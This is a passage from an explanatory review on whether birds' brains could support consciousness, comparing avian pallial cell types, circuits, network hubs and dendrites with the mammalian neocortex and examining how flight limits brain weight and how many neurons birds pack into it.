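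Hecker and colleagues tested two of these matches in living mice by attaching chicken enhancers to a gene for a fluorescent protein and putting them into the mice's brains. An enhancer from the neuron type shared by the hyperpallium and nidopallium produced a glow in layers 2 and 3 of the neocortex and in the piriform cortex, as the models had predicted. One from the mesopallium produced a faint glow in the deep layers and a much stronger one in the hippocampus and thalamus. The researchers suspect that the virus they used to deliver the enhancer caused this extra activity. Both tests show that chicken enhancers can work in mouse neurons, but not that the two species inherited the neurons in which those enhancers normally work from a common ancestor.

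The overall pattern fits neither of the older accounts. The integrating neurons of the mesopallium resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex, rather than layers 2 and 3 as Karten's account predicts. The nidopallium and hyperpallium share a cell type that resembles the neurons of layers 2 and 3, which conflicts with the embryonic account's prediction that the nidopallium has no special relationship with the neocortex. Hecker and colleagues suggest that the common ancestor already had the genetic codes, and that birds and mammals later used them in different cells. On this view, the neurons could share old genetic programs even if the circuits they form evolved separately.

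### How far the studies agree

All three teams found that inhibitory neurons had changed little and excitatory neurons much more, and all found the link between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the cortex. These results are more convincing because the teams used different methods, but the teams were not fully independent, since Fernando García-Moreno, a neurobiologist in Bilbao, helped lead both the study of birth dates and the chicken atlas.

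The studies disagree more about what the similarities mean. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues argue that the circuits evolved convergently. Hecker and colleagues allow for both convergence and the modification of inherited cells. Zaremba's doctoral thesis, *Development and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes* (2025), describes a "mosaic" in which some excitatory cells are conserved and others have diverged. On this reading, the evidence largely counts against Karten's matches and fits the embryonic account better, but it does not support a one-to-one match between regions.

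In the preprint of the chicken atlas, Zaremba and colleagues call the input neurons of the hyperpallium homologous to neurons in layers 4 and 5, which would give birds at least one inherited part of the neocortical circuit. The abstract of the *Science* version mentions no such homology and describes the mesopallium only as having gene activity "akin to" that of the claustrum and deep layers. The claims in the enhancer study also became more cautious. Its preprint highlighted the match with the upper layers, but the published abstract highlights only the mesopallium's match with the deep layers.

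One disagreement is whether birds have a counterpart to intermediate progenitors, dividing cells that greatly increase the number of neurons in the mammalian neocortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no clear counterpart in early chick embryos and took this as further evidence of separate evolution. Zaremba and colleagues also sampled later stages and did find one, though it seemed to divide less than in mammals. In this respect, birds and mammals may therefore differ only in how much these cells divide.

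In work published in 2026, Jiménez and colleagues compared the pallium of turtles and geckos and found the same basic arrangement of regions in both, including a ridge. They conclude that the last common ancestor of all amniotes probably had these regions. Turtles and geckos alone can't establish this, because both are on the reptile side of the split from mammals, and their shared features could have arisen after it. But if the ancestor did have a ridge, mammals must have transformed or reduced it, so comparing birds with mammals means comparing two altered brains rather than an altered one with an original.

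*Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (He, Streelman and Qiu, preprint, March 2026) combined existing data on 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, from lampreys to humans. It grouped related genes into families to compare species that no longer have exactly the same genes. Neurons from the hyperpallium and nidopallium again clustered together, and were closer to neurons in the reptile ridge than to those in the mammalian neocortex. He and colleagues emphasise that the major cell types are conserved across vertebrates, but these are broad categories such as "excitatory neuron", and two animals can both have excitatory neurons without having inherited the same circuit.

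### What follows for consciousness

If birds and mammals inherited the same sensory circuit from their common ancestor, and experience depends on that circuit, they could have inherited experience too. But the ancestor might have had the circuit without experience. Experience might require a larger or more strongly connected version, which birds and mammals could have developed separately.

If the circuits evolved independently in birds and mammals, and experience depends on them, then experience evolved at least twice, as Nieder thinks, and does not need one particular set of inherited cells. But experience could still have evolved only once if it depends on something older than these circuits, such as the upper brainstem, as Merker proposes.

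The 2025 results weaken the argument that birds must be conscious because they have the same cortical cells as ours, arranged differently. They have less effect on arguments about what the pallium does. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that birds and mammals seem to have evolved separately and that may be necessary for complex cognition: many neurons in the association areas, a region that works like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the association areas, and similar neural activity during working memory. Features that evolve independently in two lineages probably help with something, but not necessarily with feeling.

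A shared origin for the pallium and the neocortex would not prove that birds are conscious either. Birds and mammals both inherited a cerebellum, yet people who lose nearly all of theirs do not report any loss of conscious experience.

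## Whether the bird pallium is wired to do what the neocortex does

Researchers can compare two circuits without knowing whether they have a common origin. They can help test whether a bird's pallium does what a mammal's neocortex does by tracing which neurons send signals to which others and recording how those neurons respond.

### The circuit, relay by relay

The neocortex's canonical circuit runs from layer 4 through layers 2 and 3 to layers 5 and 6. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 also send branches sideways to other parts of the cortex, and layers 5 and 6 send signals to the striatum, the thalamus and the brainstem. Neurons in a narrow column across all the layers tend to respond to similar things, such as sounds of the same pitch.

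In *Laminar and columnar auditory cortex in avian brain*, Wang, Brzozowska-Prechtl and Karten (2010) looked for columns by placing tiny amounts of a tracer in the auditory pallium in slices of chick brain. Neurons carry the tracer along their fibres, so it marks both the cells that send signals to a spot and the places that receive signals from it. Whichever layer they placed it in, the tracer spread in a column 300 to 500 micrometres wide that crossed every layer. Signals from the thalamus entered at a layer of small, tightly packed neurons and passed to a neighbouring layer and to the mesopallium, which sent signals back. The small input neurons closely resembled a type of star-shaped cell in layer 4 of the mammalian cortex.

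Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, extended the search to vision and touch. They first shone polarised light through thin slices of pigeon brain. Nerve fibres alter the light differently depending on which way they run, so a computer can map their directions in three dimensions. In the sensory areas, most fibres ran along the boundaries between regions or straight across them. The researchers saw a similar pattern in the visual cortex of a rat, a vervet monkey and a human.

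The direction of a fibre doesn't reveal which cells it connects, so Stacho and colleagues also used tracers in pigeons and barn owls. In the visual part of the ridge, neurons in the entopallium send parallel bundles of fibres through the neighbouring nidopallium to the mesopallium. The nidopallium and mesopallium send fibres back to the entopallium and exchange signals with each other. Some neurons in the nidopallium also send long fibres sideways to nearby columns, the NCL and the arcopallium. The parts of the ridge that handle hearing and touch on the face are wired the same way.

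The Wulst has a similar circuit, with a thin input layer of small cells. This layer is thicker and more finely divided in owls than in pigeons, and owls rely on the Wulst to see depth with both eyes. Otherwise, the circuits of the two birds differ little. Owls and pigeons are only distantly related, so many other birds probably have the same basic circuit.

The match with the neocortex is not exact. Input neurons in the ridge send some signals directly to the striatum, which layer 4 neurons do not. The ridge's sensory areas also lack a direct route down to the thalamus and brainstem, so their output has to pass through the arcopallium. Stacho and colleagues describe extensive excitatory feedback to the bird's input areas, whereas layer 4 receives only modest excitatory feedback from other layers.

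Stacho and colleagues thought the common ancestor of birds and mammals probably already had a basic version of this circuit. The 2025 studies of cell types and birth dates weaken that claim for the ridge, but they don't change the tracer findings about its wiring.

### How the neurons respond

In 2015 Ana Calabrese and Sarah Woolley tested whether the bird circuit also behaves like a cortical one. Medical Xpress' *Study finds mammalian and avian brains share corticosensory microcircuit* (2015) reports that they played each of ten recorded songs 30 to 40 times to six awake zebra finches while measuring the activity of single neurons in the auditory pallium. Like the mammalian cortex, the finches' auditory pallium had excitatory cells that fire broad electrical pulses at low rates and inhibitory cells that fire narrow pulses at higher rates. Calabrese and Woolley also measured what fraction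 of neurons responded to a song and how many of the songs each neuron responded to. Both measures differed between regions and cell classes much as they do in the neocortex.

The width of a pulse is only an indirect clue to a neuron's type. In 2021 Jeremy Spool, Luke Remage-Healey and colleagues published a study of songbird neurons they had identified by molecular markers. In UMass Amherst's *Songbird Neurons for Advanced Cognition Mirror the Physiology of Mammalian Counterparts*, Remage-Healey calls the correspondence with the mammalian cortex "pretty striking".

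The review *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, von Eugen and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparable experiment on vision. Pigeons looked at pictures of animate and inanimate things without having to sort them. A simple computer program could not use the activity of neurons in the entopallium to tell the two categories apart, but it could use the activity of neurons in the ventrolateral mesopallium, which receives the entopallium's signals. Its accuracy improved as more of these neurons were included. The pigeons' visual system had therefore extracted some information about the category by the second stage, as a mammal's visual cortex does.

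These recordings are good evidence that the bird pallium processes sensory signals in stages, as the neocortex does, but they are weaker evidence about consciousness. Güntürkün's group describes the finches' auditory circuit as mainly feedforward, and the pigeon experiment also concerned feedforward processing. According to recurrent processing theory, feedforward processing can happen without any experience.

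### The association area without layers

The layered plan is limited to the sensory areas. At the back of the nidopallium, which includes the NCL, Stacho and colleagues found a mosaic of patches whose fibres run in different directions. Fibres cross at right angles in some patches, but no regular pattern extends across the whole area.

Neurons in the NCL nevertheless carry much the same information as neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues report that this information includes upcoming decisions, the expected value of a stimulus, items held in working memory, numbers and abstract rules. They also report that the NCL is a single field in pigeons and chickens, but that in zebra finches and carrion crows it has at least three subdivisions spread across the back of the nidopallium. They compare this with the larger, more subdivided prefrontal cortex of primates.

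The polarised-light images came from pigeons, but Nieder recorded from crows. A similar map of a crow's larger NCL would help test the claim that a crow's experience doesn't need layers. Much of this evidence also comes from people who work together. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün co-wrote the 2020 circuit study, the 2021 review, *Conscious birds* and the main study of the pigeon's hubs. Wang's and Calabrese's groups worked separately from him, and their results on the auditory pallium agree with his.

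### A mouse with scrambled layers

A mutant mouse called reeler provides a more direct test of what layers contribute. It lacks reelin, a protein that guides young neurons to their places as the cortex develops. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* (Guy and Staiger, 2017) reports that in the part of the reeler cortex that handles touch, the layers disappear completely and neurons that would normally lie at different depths are mixed together.

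The neurons are still there, in roughly normal numbers, and most keep their usual properties. They also connect to the right cells. Fibres from the thalamus take unusual routes through the cortex but still reach the cells that should have formed layer 4. The cortex keeps an orderly map of the whiskers, and touching a whisker activates the right place on the map.

Reeler mice see about as sharply as other mice, judging by the head movements they make to follow drifting stripes. In one experiment, they learned to swim to a hidden platform marked by a striped pattern as quickly as normal mice did, and they still remembered the task months later. But they are slightly worse at telling the orientations of stripes apart, and more of their visual neurons respond to very large parts of the visual field. The thalamus also has a weaker effect on their cortex, although changes within the cortex compensate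 for this.

Guy and Staiger conclude that layers as such have no function in processing information. They suggest layers might save space and wiring, or help signals arrive together. They estimate that an extra millimetre of fibre delays a signal by about three-quarters of a millisecond, which could add up over several relays.

Deficits in reeler mice are hard to interpret, mainly because reelin also affects how synapses, the junctions between neurons, work in adults. Any deficit could come from altered synapses instead of the missing layers. The same problem applies to Key's argument that mice with disordered layers have neurological deficits. The abilities that reeler mice keep are easier to interpret, because they evidently don't require layers. But researchers have tested relatively few abilities, partly because the mice also have a damaged cerebellum and move unsteadily.

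The reeler mouse therefore weakens the case for layers, but it doesn't show that experience survives without them. A sceptic would attribute behaviour like following stripes and learning a maze to unconscious processing. The mice also keep their large pyramidal cells, although the long dendrites of some of these cells lie sideways or point downwards, so a theorist who thinks experience depends on those dendrites could accept everything Guy and Staiger report.

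Guy and Staiger also cite birds as evidence that refined perception doesn't need layers. Three years later, Stacho and colleagues described layer-like sensory areas in pigeons and owls, so this argument now applies mainly to the NCL and other association areas.

### Hubs for a global workspace

Global workspace theory depends less on layers than on connections between distant brain regions, and *The conscious crow* argues that the theory never explicitly required a cortex.

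Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013), in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, looked for the theory's core of hubs in the pigeon. They divided one hemisphere into 52 regions and searched more than four decades of tracing studies for connections between them. They scored each possible connection 1 if someone had demonstrated it and 0 otherwise. The resulting map had 344 of 2,652 possible connections.

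To find the hubs, they calculated how often each region lay on the shortest routes between other regions. The five highest-scoring regions were also the only ones in the top ten for both incoming and outgoing connections. They are the NCL, two parts of the arcopallium, the parahippocampal area (part of the bird's hippocampal formation) and the dorsolateral corticoid area, whose connections resemble those of the mammalian cingulate cortex. Prefrontal, premotor and hippocampal regions are also hubs in mammals.

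The researchers then looked for modules, groups of regions with more connections inside the group than outside it. Their computer program repeatedly found two large modules. When they adjusted the grouping by hand, they got five, which scored slightly better and made more anatomical sense. Three of these deal mainly with vision, hearing and the internal state of the body. The other two centre on the NCL and the hippocampus.

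They also compared the pigeon's brain with two sets of random networks to test whether it is a "small-world" network, in which neighbouring regions are tightly clustered but a signal can still travel between any two regions in a few steps.

| Network | Clustering | Average steps between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeon forebrain | 0.36 | 2.40 |
| Random, with the same total number of connections | 0.26 | 1.76 |
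| Random, with each region also keeping its own number of connections | 0.25 | 2.31 |

Compared with the first set, the pigeon has more clustering but also longer routes. The two differences almost cancel out, giving a small-world index of 1.04, which Shanahan and colleagues call insignificant. Compared with the second set, its routes are about as short, and the index rises to 1.40, between published values for the cat (1.30) and the macaque (1.71). The claim that pigeons have a small-world brain therefore depends on the second comparison. This comparison is reasonable because it separates the pattern of connections from the fact that some regions have more of them.

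The hubs are less closely connected to one another than a workspace theorist might hope. Only the NCL and the two parts of the arcopallium form a rich club, a set of well-connected regions that are also well connected to each other. In the study's list of connections, just five of the ten pairs of hubs are directly linked, each in both directions. The NCL has no listed direct connection with the parahippocampal or dorsolateral corticoid area, so its signals would have to reach them through other regions, such as the arcopallium. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe the five hubs as densely interconnected, which seems too strong.

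A map of ones and zeros also does not distinguish a thick bundle of fibres from a few stray fibres, and a zero may only mean that nobody has found the connection yet. However, *The songbird connectome (OSCINE-NET.ORG)* (2024) reports that songbirds, like pigeons, have a small-world network, with a small set of hubs connected to each other and to regions across the brain.

Having hubs is not a distinctive sign of consciousness. Güntürkün and colleagues point out that the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, also has a small core of hubs. They think the pigeon's network is remarkable for which regions are hubs. This is a good reason to compare pigeons with mammals, but it doesn't show that the pigeon's hubs support ignition, the self-sustaining burst of activity that the theory requires. Only recordings from several hubs at once could show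 that ignition occurs, because a map of connections just shows where such activity could travel.

### Signals that travel back

The tracing studies show almost conclusively that birds have the feedback connections that recurrent processing theory requires. Their findings differ more on how strong these connections are.

*Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on one of these connections, between the entopallium (E) and the ventrolateral mesopallium (MVL). The researchers injected pigeons, three for each comparison, with a modified herpes virus that travels forwards along nerve fibres and crosses into the next neuron. After 56 hours, virus injected into the entopallium had labelled many neurons in the mesopallium, whereas virus injected into the mesopallium had labelled only a few in the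 entopallium.

A second tracer, which travels backwards, showed that some of the mesopallium neurons that receive signals from the entopallium also send signals back, forming a direct loop between the two regions.

Lu and colleagues also estimated the strength of the connection in each direction, and found the forward direction 2.12 times as strong. They based this on published data on gene activity in chickens, not on measurements in pigeons. They used a computer program to predict how well the molecules that one group of neurons releases, or carries on its surface, would match the receptors of the other. The data covered 1,620 cells from the entopallium but only 75 from the mesopallium, and the program relied on a database of mouse and human molecules. The ratio agrees with the tracing results about which direction dominates, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the neurons affect one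 another.

Sparse feedback from the mesopallium seems to conflict with the extensive feedback that Stacho and colleagues described. This may be partly because Stacho's group included signals from the nidopallium next to the entopallium, whereas Lu's group studied only those from the mesopallium. Stacho's group also used a tracer that revealed fibres in brain slices, while Lu's group used a virus that labelled whole neurons on the far side of a synapse. A few fibres that branch widely could look extensive with the tracer but sparse with the virus.

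This also may not be the right feedback to measure, since Lamme's account concerns signals between higher and lower visual areas. Stacho and colleagues treat the entopallium and mesopallium as stages of a single local circuit, comparable to the layers in one patch of cortex, whereas Lu and colleagues treat them as a lower and a higher visual area. The pigeon experiment with animate and inanimate pictures supports Lu's view, since only the mesopallium carried information about the category. But neurons in higher areas usually respond to larger parts of the visual field, and when Lu's group recorded from 40 neurons, the mesopallial ones responded to patches of about the same size as the entopallial ones did, though more elongated.

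The density of a connection does not show how much it matters to experience, because even a sparse one can have a large effect if it reaches the right cells at the right time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the returning signals may influence the entopallium selectively, but they call for more work on what the loop does. Researchers could switch off the returning fibres while a pigeon reports what it sees. Güntürkün and colleagues note that optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, already works in pigeons. If the bird still responded to the stimulus but stopped reporting it reliably, the feedback would be doing something close to what, according to the theory, it does in people.

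### The reach of a bird's dendrites

A more specific theory ties experience to the long dendrites of layer 5 cells. In a mouse, these dendrites are roughly half a millimetre long or more.

Bird neurons look quite different, at least where researchers have measured them. In the chick's auditory pallium, Wang and colleagues found no pyramidal cells with long dendrites spanning several layers. The dendrites of the small input neurons spanned less than 100 micrometres. Those of two larger, dye-filled neurons covered areas of 140 by 170 and 180 by 200 micrometres.

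Lu and colleagues reconstructed 14 neurons in the pigeon's mesopallium that received signals from the entopallium. The dendrites reached an average of 106 micrometres from the cell body and branched most densely at about 31 micrometres. These figures are probably too low, because cutting the tissue into slices only 50 micrometres thick will have removed some branches. But slicing is unlikely to have made neurons with a long pyramidal dendrite look compact and star-shaped.

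This is evidence against the theory's mechanism in its familiar form, though only for the cells examined. Neither study measured neurons in the arcopallium, which Karten matched with the output layers of the cortex, or in the NCL. The theory also depends on how dendrites function, and their shape is only indirect evidence of that. Neurons receive many of their signals on small spines along their dendrites. Lu's group found that thin spines made up 41 per cent of those near the cell body and 87 per cent of those farthest away, so different parts of the cell might handle signals differently.

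Neither team tested whether bird dendrites produce calcium spikes, or whether feedback to one part of a cell amplifies its response to signals arriving at another. With these properties, a short dendrite might serve the same function as a long one. Even without them, a small group of bird neurons could still combine feedback with other signals, as Marvan and colleagues' broader version of the idea would allow. Supporters of that version would have to specify in advance what such a group should look like, because otherwise almost any circuit with feedback would qualify.

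### The missing search for a grid

Stacho and colleagues describe a "perfect grid-like pattern" in the nidopallium, where bundles of fibres cross at right angles. Integrated information theorists are interested in a different kind of grid, a pattern of causes and effects among neurons. Their anatomical evidence for it is the mosaic of same-type cell columns in the mouse cortex. Two sets of fibres can cross without forming a causal grid or a mosaic of columns.

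Nobody has yet identified such a mosaic in birds, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün write that it is unclear what kind of network a bird's columns form. To find out, researchers would have to map cells of a single type across a sheet of the sensory pallium, check whether they form evenly spaced clusters, and trace how neighbouring clusters affect one another. They can now use the gene-activity atlases of the chicken brain to choose suitable cell types. They would have to search the NCL separately, since its patches are no reason to expect the same arrangement there.

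## How flight limits brain weight, and how many neurons birds fit into it

A brain with the right wiring could still be too small to support consciousness. The argument from size has three steps: flying animals must be light, which limits the weight of their bodies and brains; small brains hold few neurons; and animals with few neurons can't have rich experience, or perhaps any. Researchers can check the first two steps by weighing birds and counting cells, but the third depends on what neuron numbers contribute to consciousness.

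### What extra weight costs a flying bird

A bird in level flight uses power mainly to hold up its weight and to overcome the drag on its body. *Air speeds of migrating birds observed by ornithodolite* (Pennycuick, Åkesson and Hedenström, 2013) explains that as speed rises, holding up the weight takes less power and overcoming drag takes more. Total power therefore follows a U-shaped curve, and the bird needs the least power to stay in the air at the speed at the bottom of the U.

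Bishop, Halsey and Askew (2024), in *Flying fast improves aerodynamic economy of heavier birds*, give the standard rule for how this minimum power changes with body mass. If P is power and M is mass, then

P₂ / P₁ = (M₂ / M₁)ᵇ

Between species of different sizes, the exponent b is 1.17, so a bird twice as heavy needs about 2.25 times the power. When a single bird takes on a load, b is higher, at 1.25, because its wings stay the same size.

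Suppose a raven weighs 1.2 kilograms, including a brain of 15 grams. Doubling the brain's weight would bring the bird to 1,215 grams, an increase of 1.25 per cent. Raising 1.0125 to the power 1.25 gives about 1.016, so the raven would need about 1.6 per cent more power to fly. With a brain as heavy as a chimpanzee's, it would carry about 366 extra grams and need roughly 40 per cent more power, even if its skull could hold a brain that size.

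The extra power needed to carry a modest load may be lower still, because birds often fly faster than the speed that takes the least power. At higher speeds, more of the power goes to overcoming drag, and a load that doesn't widen the body adds little drag. Bishop's team calculated that the exponent b falls to 0.88 for pigeons at their usual 21 metres per second. With that value, a second brain would increase the power a raven needs to fly by about 1.1 per cent.

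Bishop and colleagues tested how added weight affects flight by fitting homing pigeons with heart monitors and thin lead chest plates and releasing them 10.4 kilometres from their loft. Each bird flew once with a plate and once without. Plates weighing 5 and 10 per cent of body mass raised the pigeons' heart rates by only 1.8 and 3.3 per cent. The researchers estimated that energy use rose by 3.7 and 6.7 per cent, which corresponds to energy use scaling with total mass to the power of 0.81 and 0.67. The heavier plates weighed around 40 grams, about fifty times as much as a pigeon's forebrain.

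These energy figures are estimates based on heart rate, and only 11 birds gave usable results for each load. But *Effects of tag mass on the physiology and behaviour*, which measured the energy use of bats in a wind tunnel, also found a smaller effect than theory predicts. Six noctule bats carried tags weighing 14 per cent of their body mass. The predicted rise in power was 26 per cent, but the study found no significant rise on average. Measurements varied a great deal between flights, so the study could have missed a moderate rise.

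Neither experiment quite reproduces the effect of a larger brain, which would shift the bird's balance forwards and require a bigger skull and stronger neck muscles. A bird also carries its brain all its life, whereas it can burn off fat. Some birds put on far more fat than any plausible brain would weigh. Bar-tailed godwits, for example, roughly double their body mass before crossing the Pacific. That fat makes up for its weight by fuelling the journey, but a larger brain would have to do so in some other way.

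Flight seems to limit body size. Pennycuick and colleagues calculate that a mute swan, about two and a half times as heavy as a greylag goose, needs 155 per cent more power to stay up. As birds get larger, the power that their muscles, heart and lungs can supply rises more slowly than the power they need. Swans have only just enough to fly near the speed that takes the least power, whereas smaller birds have some to spare. The team's measurements of 31 species migrating along the Swedish coast fit this explanation, because the small species exceeded their minimum-power speeds by more than the large ones did. Sato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling of Soaring Seabirds and Implications for Flight Abilities of Giant Pterosaurs*, note that theory predicts a maximum size for flying animals, but that this maximum is hard to calculate because wings and styles of flight vary so much.

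Nine-kilogram swans can fly, so a raven is well below the weight limit for flight. Its brain makes up little more than 1 per cent of its weight, and it could still fly with a brain of 20 or 30 grams. But every gram adds to the energy a bird needs to fly, and natural selection can act on a 1 per cent increase if it recurs on every flight. This would favour light brains without setting a fixed limit on them.

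### Flightless birds and fossil brains

If the need to fly had limited brain weight, birds that lost the ability to fly should have been free to evolve larger brains. The ostrich does have the largest brain of any bird. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, found that its forebrain weighs about 16 grams, compared with 5 grams in a carrion crow. But an ostrich weighs about 100 kilograms and the crow less than half a kilogram, so the forebrain makes up about 0.016 per cent of the ostrich's weight, compared with about 1.1 per cent of the crow's.

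Much of this difference has nothing to do with flight, because large animals generally have small brains for their size. Even so, flightless birds show no sign of having evolved relatively larger brains after losing flight. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* describes palaeognaths, the group that includes ostriches, emus, rheas and kiwis, as having relatively small brains. The group also includes the tinamous, which can fly, but poorly.

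The ostrich's small brain is weaker evidence against a weight limit than it looks. Losing flight makes a large brain easier to carry but no more useful. A grazing bird that escapes predators by running might have gained little from extra brain tissue. The ostrich's ancestors may also have had small brains before they stopped flying. A better test would compare many flightless species with their closest flying relatives and allow for differences in diet, predators and body size. If brains repeatedly grew after birds lost flight, that would strengthen the case for a weight limit.

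Living birds have larger and rounder brains than other reptiles, mainly because the forebrain and cerebellum have expanded. According to *Whence the birds*, researchers have traditionally linked these changes to the origin of flight, but fossils suggest that some of the enlargement came earlier. Palaeontologists estimate the size and shape of an extinct animal's brain from an endocast, a mould of the inside of its skull. *Multiphase progenetic development shaped the brain of flying archosaurs* compares endocasts from across the wider group that includes birds, crocodiles and dinosaurs, and finds that brains grew relative to bodies in several phases. One took place among the feathered dinosaurs from which birds descend, as their bodies became smaller. Early birds later used these relatively large brains in flight.

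So a relatively large brain came before flight, at least in part. If a dinosaur's descendants shrink and their brains shrink proportionally less, the brain becomes a larger share of body weight even though it gets no heavier. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about living animals, whose relative brain size often changes because selection acted on the body.

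Flight also creates a need for neurons. Kverková's team found that the number of neurons in a bird's cerebellum, which helps control movement, is close to the number expected for its body size. They suggest that this may be because active flight requires many cerebellar neurons but rules out a much larger brain. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation. Neither that correlation nor the evidence from ostriches and endocasts measures the largest brain a bird could carry.

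### How to count a brain's neurons

Even if flight keeps brains light, a light brain can still hold many neurons if each one takes up less room than in other animals. For a long time nobody knew whether bird neurons did. The traditional method was to cut a brain into very thin slices, stain them and count the cells under a microscope, which took so long that few people attempted whole brains.

In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind a piece of brain in a detergent solution until only the cell nuclei remain intact. They stain the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count those in a few tiny drops. Each cell has one nucleus, so they can scale up this count to estimate the number of cells in the whole piece. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons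 shows what share of the cells are neurons. Bird brains need some extra care because birds' red blood cells, unlike those of mammals, also have nuclei. Researchers can recognise these by their oval shape and the way they glow.

According to Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*, this method can process a whole bird brain in a day. Grinding destroys the tissue, so the method gives the number of neurons in each piece but not their shapes or connections.

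In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel, Pavel Němec and colleagues applied the method to 28 species. IFLScience's *Ounce For Ounce, Birds Have More Neurons In Their Brains Than Mammals* lists them as 11 parrots, 13 songbirds (a group that includes crows), an emu, a barn owl, a pigeon and a junglefowl, the wild form of the chicken. On average, the parrots and songbirds had twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight.

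Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, reports 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons in parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion in songbirds, with the macaw and the raven at the top of the two ranges. Lewis describes these as counts for the pallium, but they are almost certainly totals for the whole brain, since a raven's pallium has about 17 times as many neurons as a pigeon's, or somewhere above a billion.

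A raven's brain has about 145 million neurons per gram, if its 2.17 billion neurons fit into 15 grams. A macaw's brain of around 20 grams would have nearly 160 million per gram. By the team's average, a primate brain of the same weight would have about half as many, or a little over 70 million per gram.

Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) reports that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, although the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is about the size of a lemon. Ströckens and colleagues cite an estimate of 68 million neurons for the prefrontal region of one hemisphere in a rhesus macaque, and a finding that this region holds about 8 per cent of a primate's cortical neurons. These figures imply that the macaque has about 850 million cortical neurons in each hemisphere, or 1.7 billion in all.

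The macaw's advantage comes partly from having a larger share of its neurons in the pallium than mammals do. In mammals, most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reanalyses the 2016 counts and finds 0.26 pallial neurons for each cerebellar neuron in mammals, 0.7 in most birds, 0.98 in songbirds and 1.6 in parrots. Comparing whole brains would therefore understate how many neurons a macaw has in the pallium, the part that matters most to the debate.

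### A crow and a pigeon of the same weight

The macaw and the raven are extreme cases. In 2022 Ströckens and colleagues published neuron counts for six species, including some not known for cleverness. They counted the neurons in one hemisphere in each of four birds per species. The table shows twice their averages, to cover both hemispheres.

| Species | Body weight | Weight of the pallium | Neurons in the pallium | Neurons per gram |
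|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 469 g | 0.7 g | 80 million | 118 million |
| Chicken | 1.6 kg | 0.9 g | 124 million | 145 million |
| Ostrich | about 100 kg | 15.0 g | 416 million | 27 million |
| Hooded crow | 406 g | 4.6 g | 604 million | 135 million |
| Carrion crow | 463 g | 4.3 g | 672 million | 156 million |
| Rook | 463 g | 4.2 g | 817 million | 197 million |

The pigeons and carrion crows weighed almost the same, and both species fly well, but the crow has more than eight times as many neurons in its pallium. This is mostly because the crow's pallium is six times as heavy, as it has only 1.3 times as many neurons per gram. By the rule for added loads, the crow's heavier forebrain should raise the power it needs for flight by only about 1 per cent.

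A flying bird of the pigeon's weight could therefore have more neurons than the pigeon does. Body weight predicts neuron numbers well within many groups. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calculates that it accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and about 90 per cent among primates. But these trends describe what evolution has usually produced, and a lineage can depart far from them, as crows have. One difference is that crows and parrots hatch helpless and develop for a long time in the nest, which seems to give the pallium longer to add neurons.

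An ostrich's pallium weighs three and a half times as much as a carrion crow's but has fewer neurons, because they are less densely packed. Brain weight alone is therefore a poor guide to neuron number, even among birds. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* notes that large-bodied birds such as ostriches, emus and turkeys disrupt any correlation between a species' absolute brain size and how often it invents new ways of feeding.

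As Ströckens and colleagues expected, the crows stood out in the nidopallium and mesopallium, which the researchers treat as association areas. These two regions hold about twice as many neurons in crows as in ostriches, whereas the hyperpallium, which is largely visual, holds similar numbers in both. Only about one in seven of a carrion crow's pallial neurons is in the hyperpallium, so the large counts in crows come mostly from the dorsal ventricular ridge.

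The researchers also compare crows with primates. A crow's nidopallium and mesopallium together have 200 to 300 million neurons per hemisphere. The prefrontal region has 68 million in a rhesus macaque and 115 million in a baboon, and the researchers predict just under 300 million in a chimpanzee.

This comparison is biased in the crow's favour because the nidopallium and mesopallium contain about four-fifths of a carrion crow's pallial neurons, whereas the prefrontal region contains only about 8 per cent of a monkey's cortical neurons. Monkeys have plenty of association cortex outside the prefrontal region, and the nidopallium includes some sensory areas. It would be fairer to compare the prefrontal region with the NCL, but Ströckens and colleagues didn't count the NCL separately because its borders are hard to see without special stains. A carrion crow has about 0.7 billion neurons in its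 whole pallium, compared with about 1.7 billion in a rhesus macaque's whole cortex. The crow's count is lower but still remarkable for a bird weighing less than half a kilogram.

### Four jumps in 300 million years

To trace how these differences evolved, Kverková and colleagues counted neurons in 107 species of reptile and 37 of bird, and added published figures to reach a total of 251 species. For a given body weight, birds have on average about 21 times as many neurons as reptiles, and mammals about 20 times as many. The goldcrest, a songbird weighing 4.5 grams, has about 164 million neurons in its brain, twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile.

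The team then looked for points on the family tree where the relationship between neuron number and body weight changed abruptly. They found only four: at the origin of birds, at the origin of mammals, in the monkeys and apes, and in the "core land birds", a group that includes hawks, owls, falcons, parrots and songbirds. Pigeons, chickens, ducks and ostriches do not belong to the core land birds. More shifts may turn up as researchers count neurons in more species.

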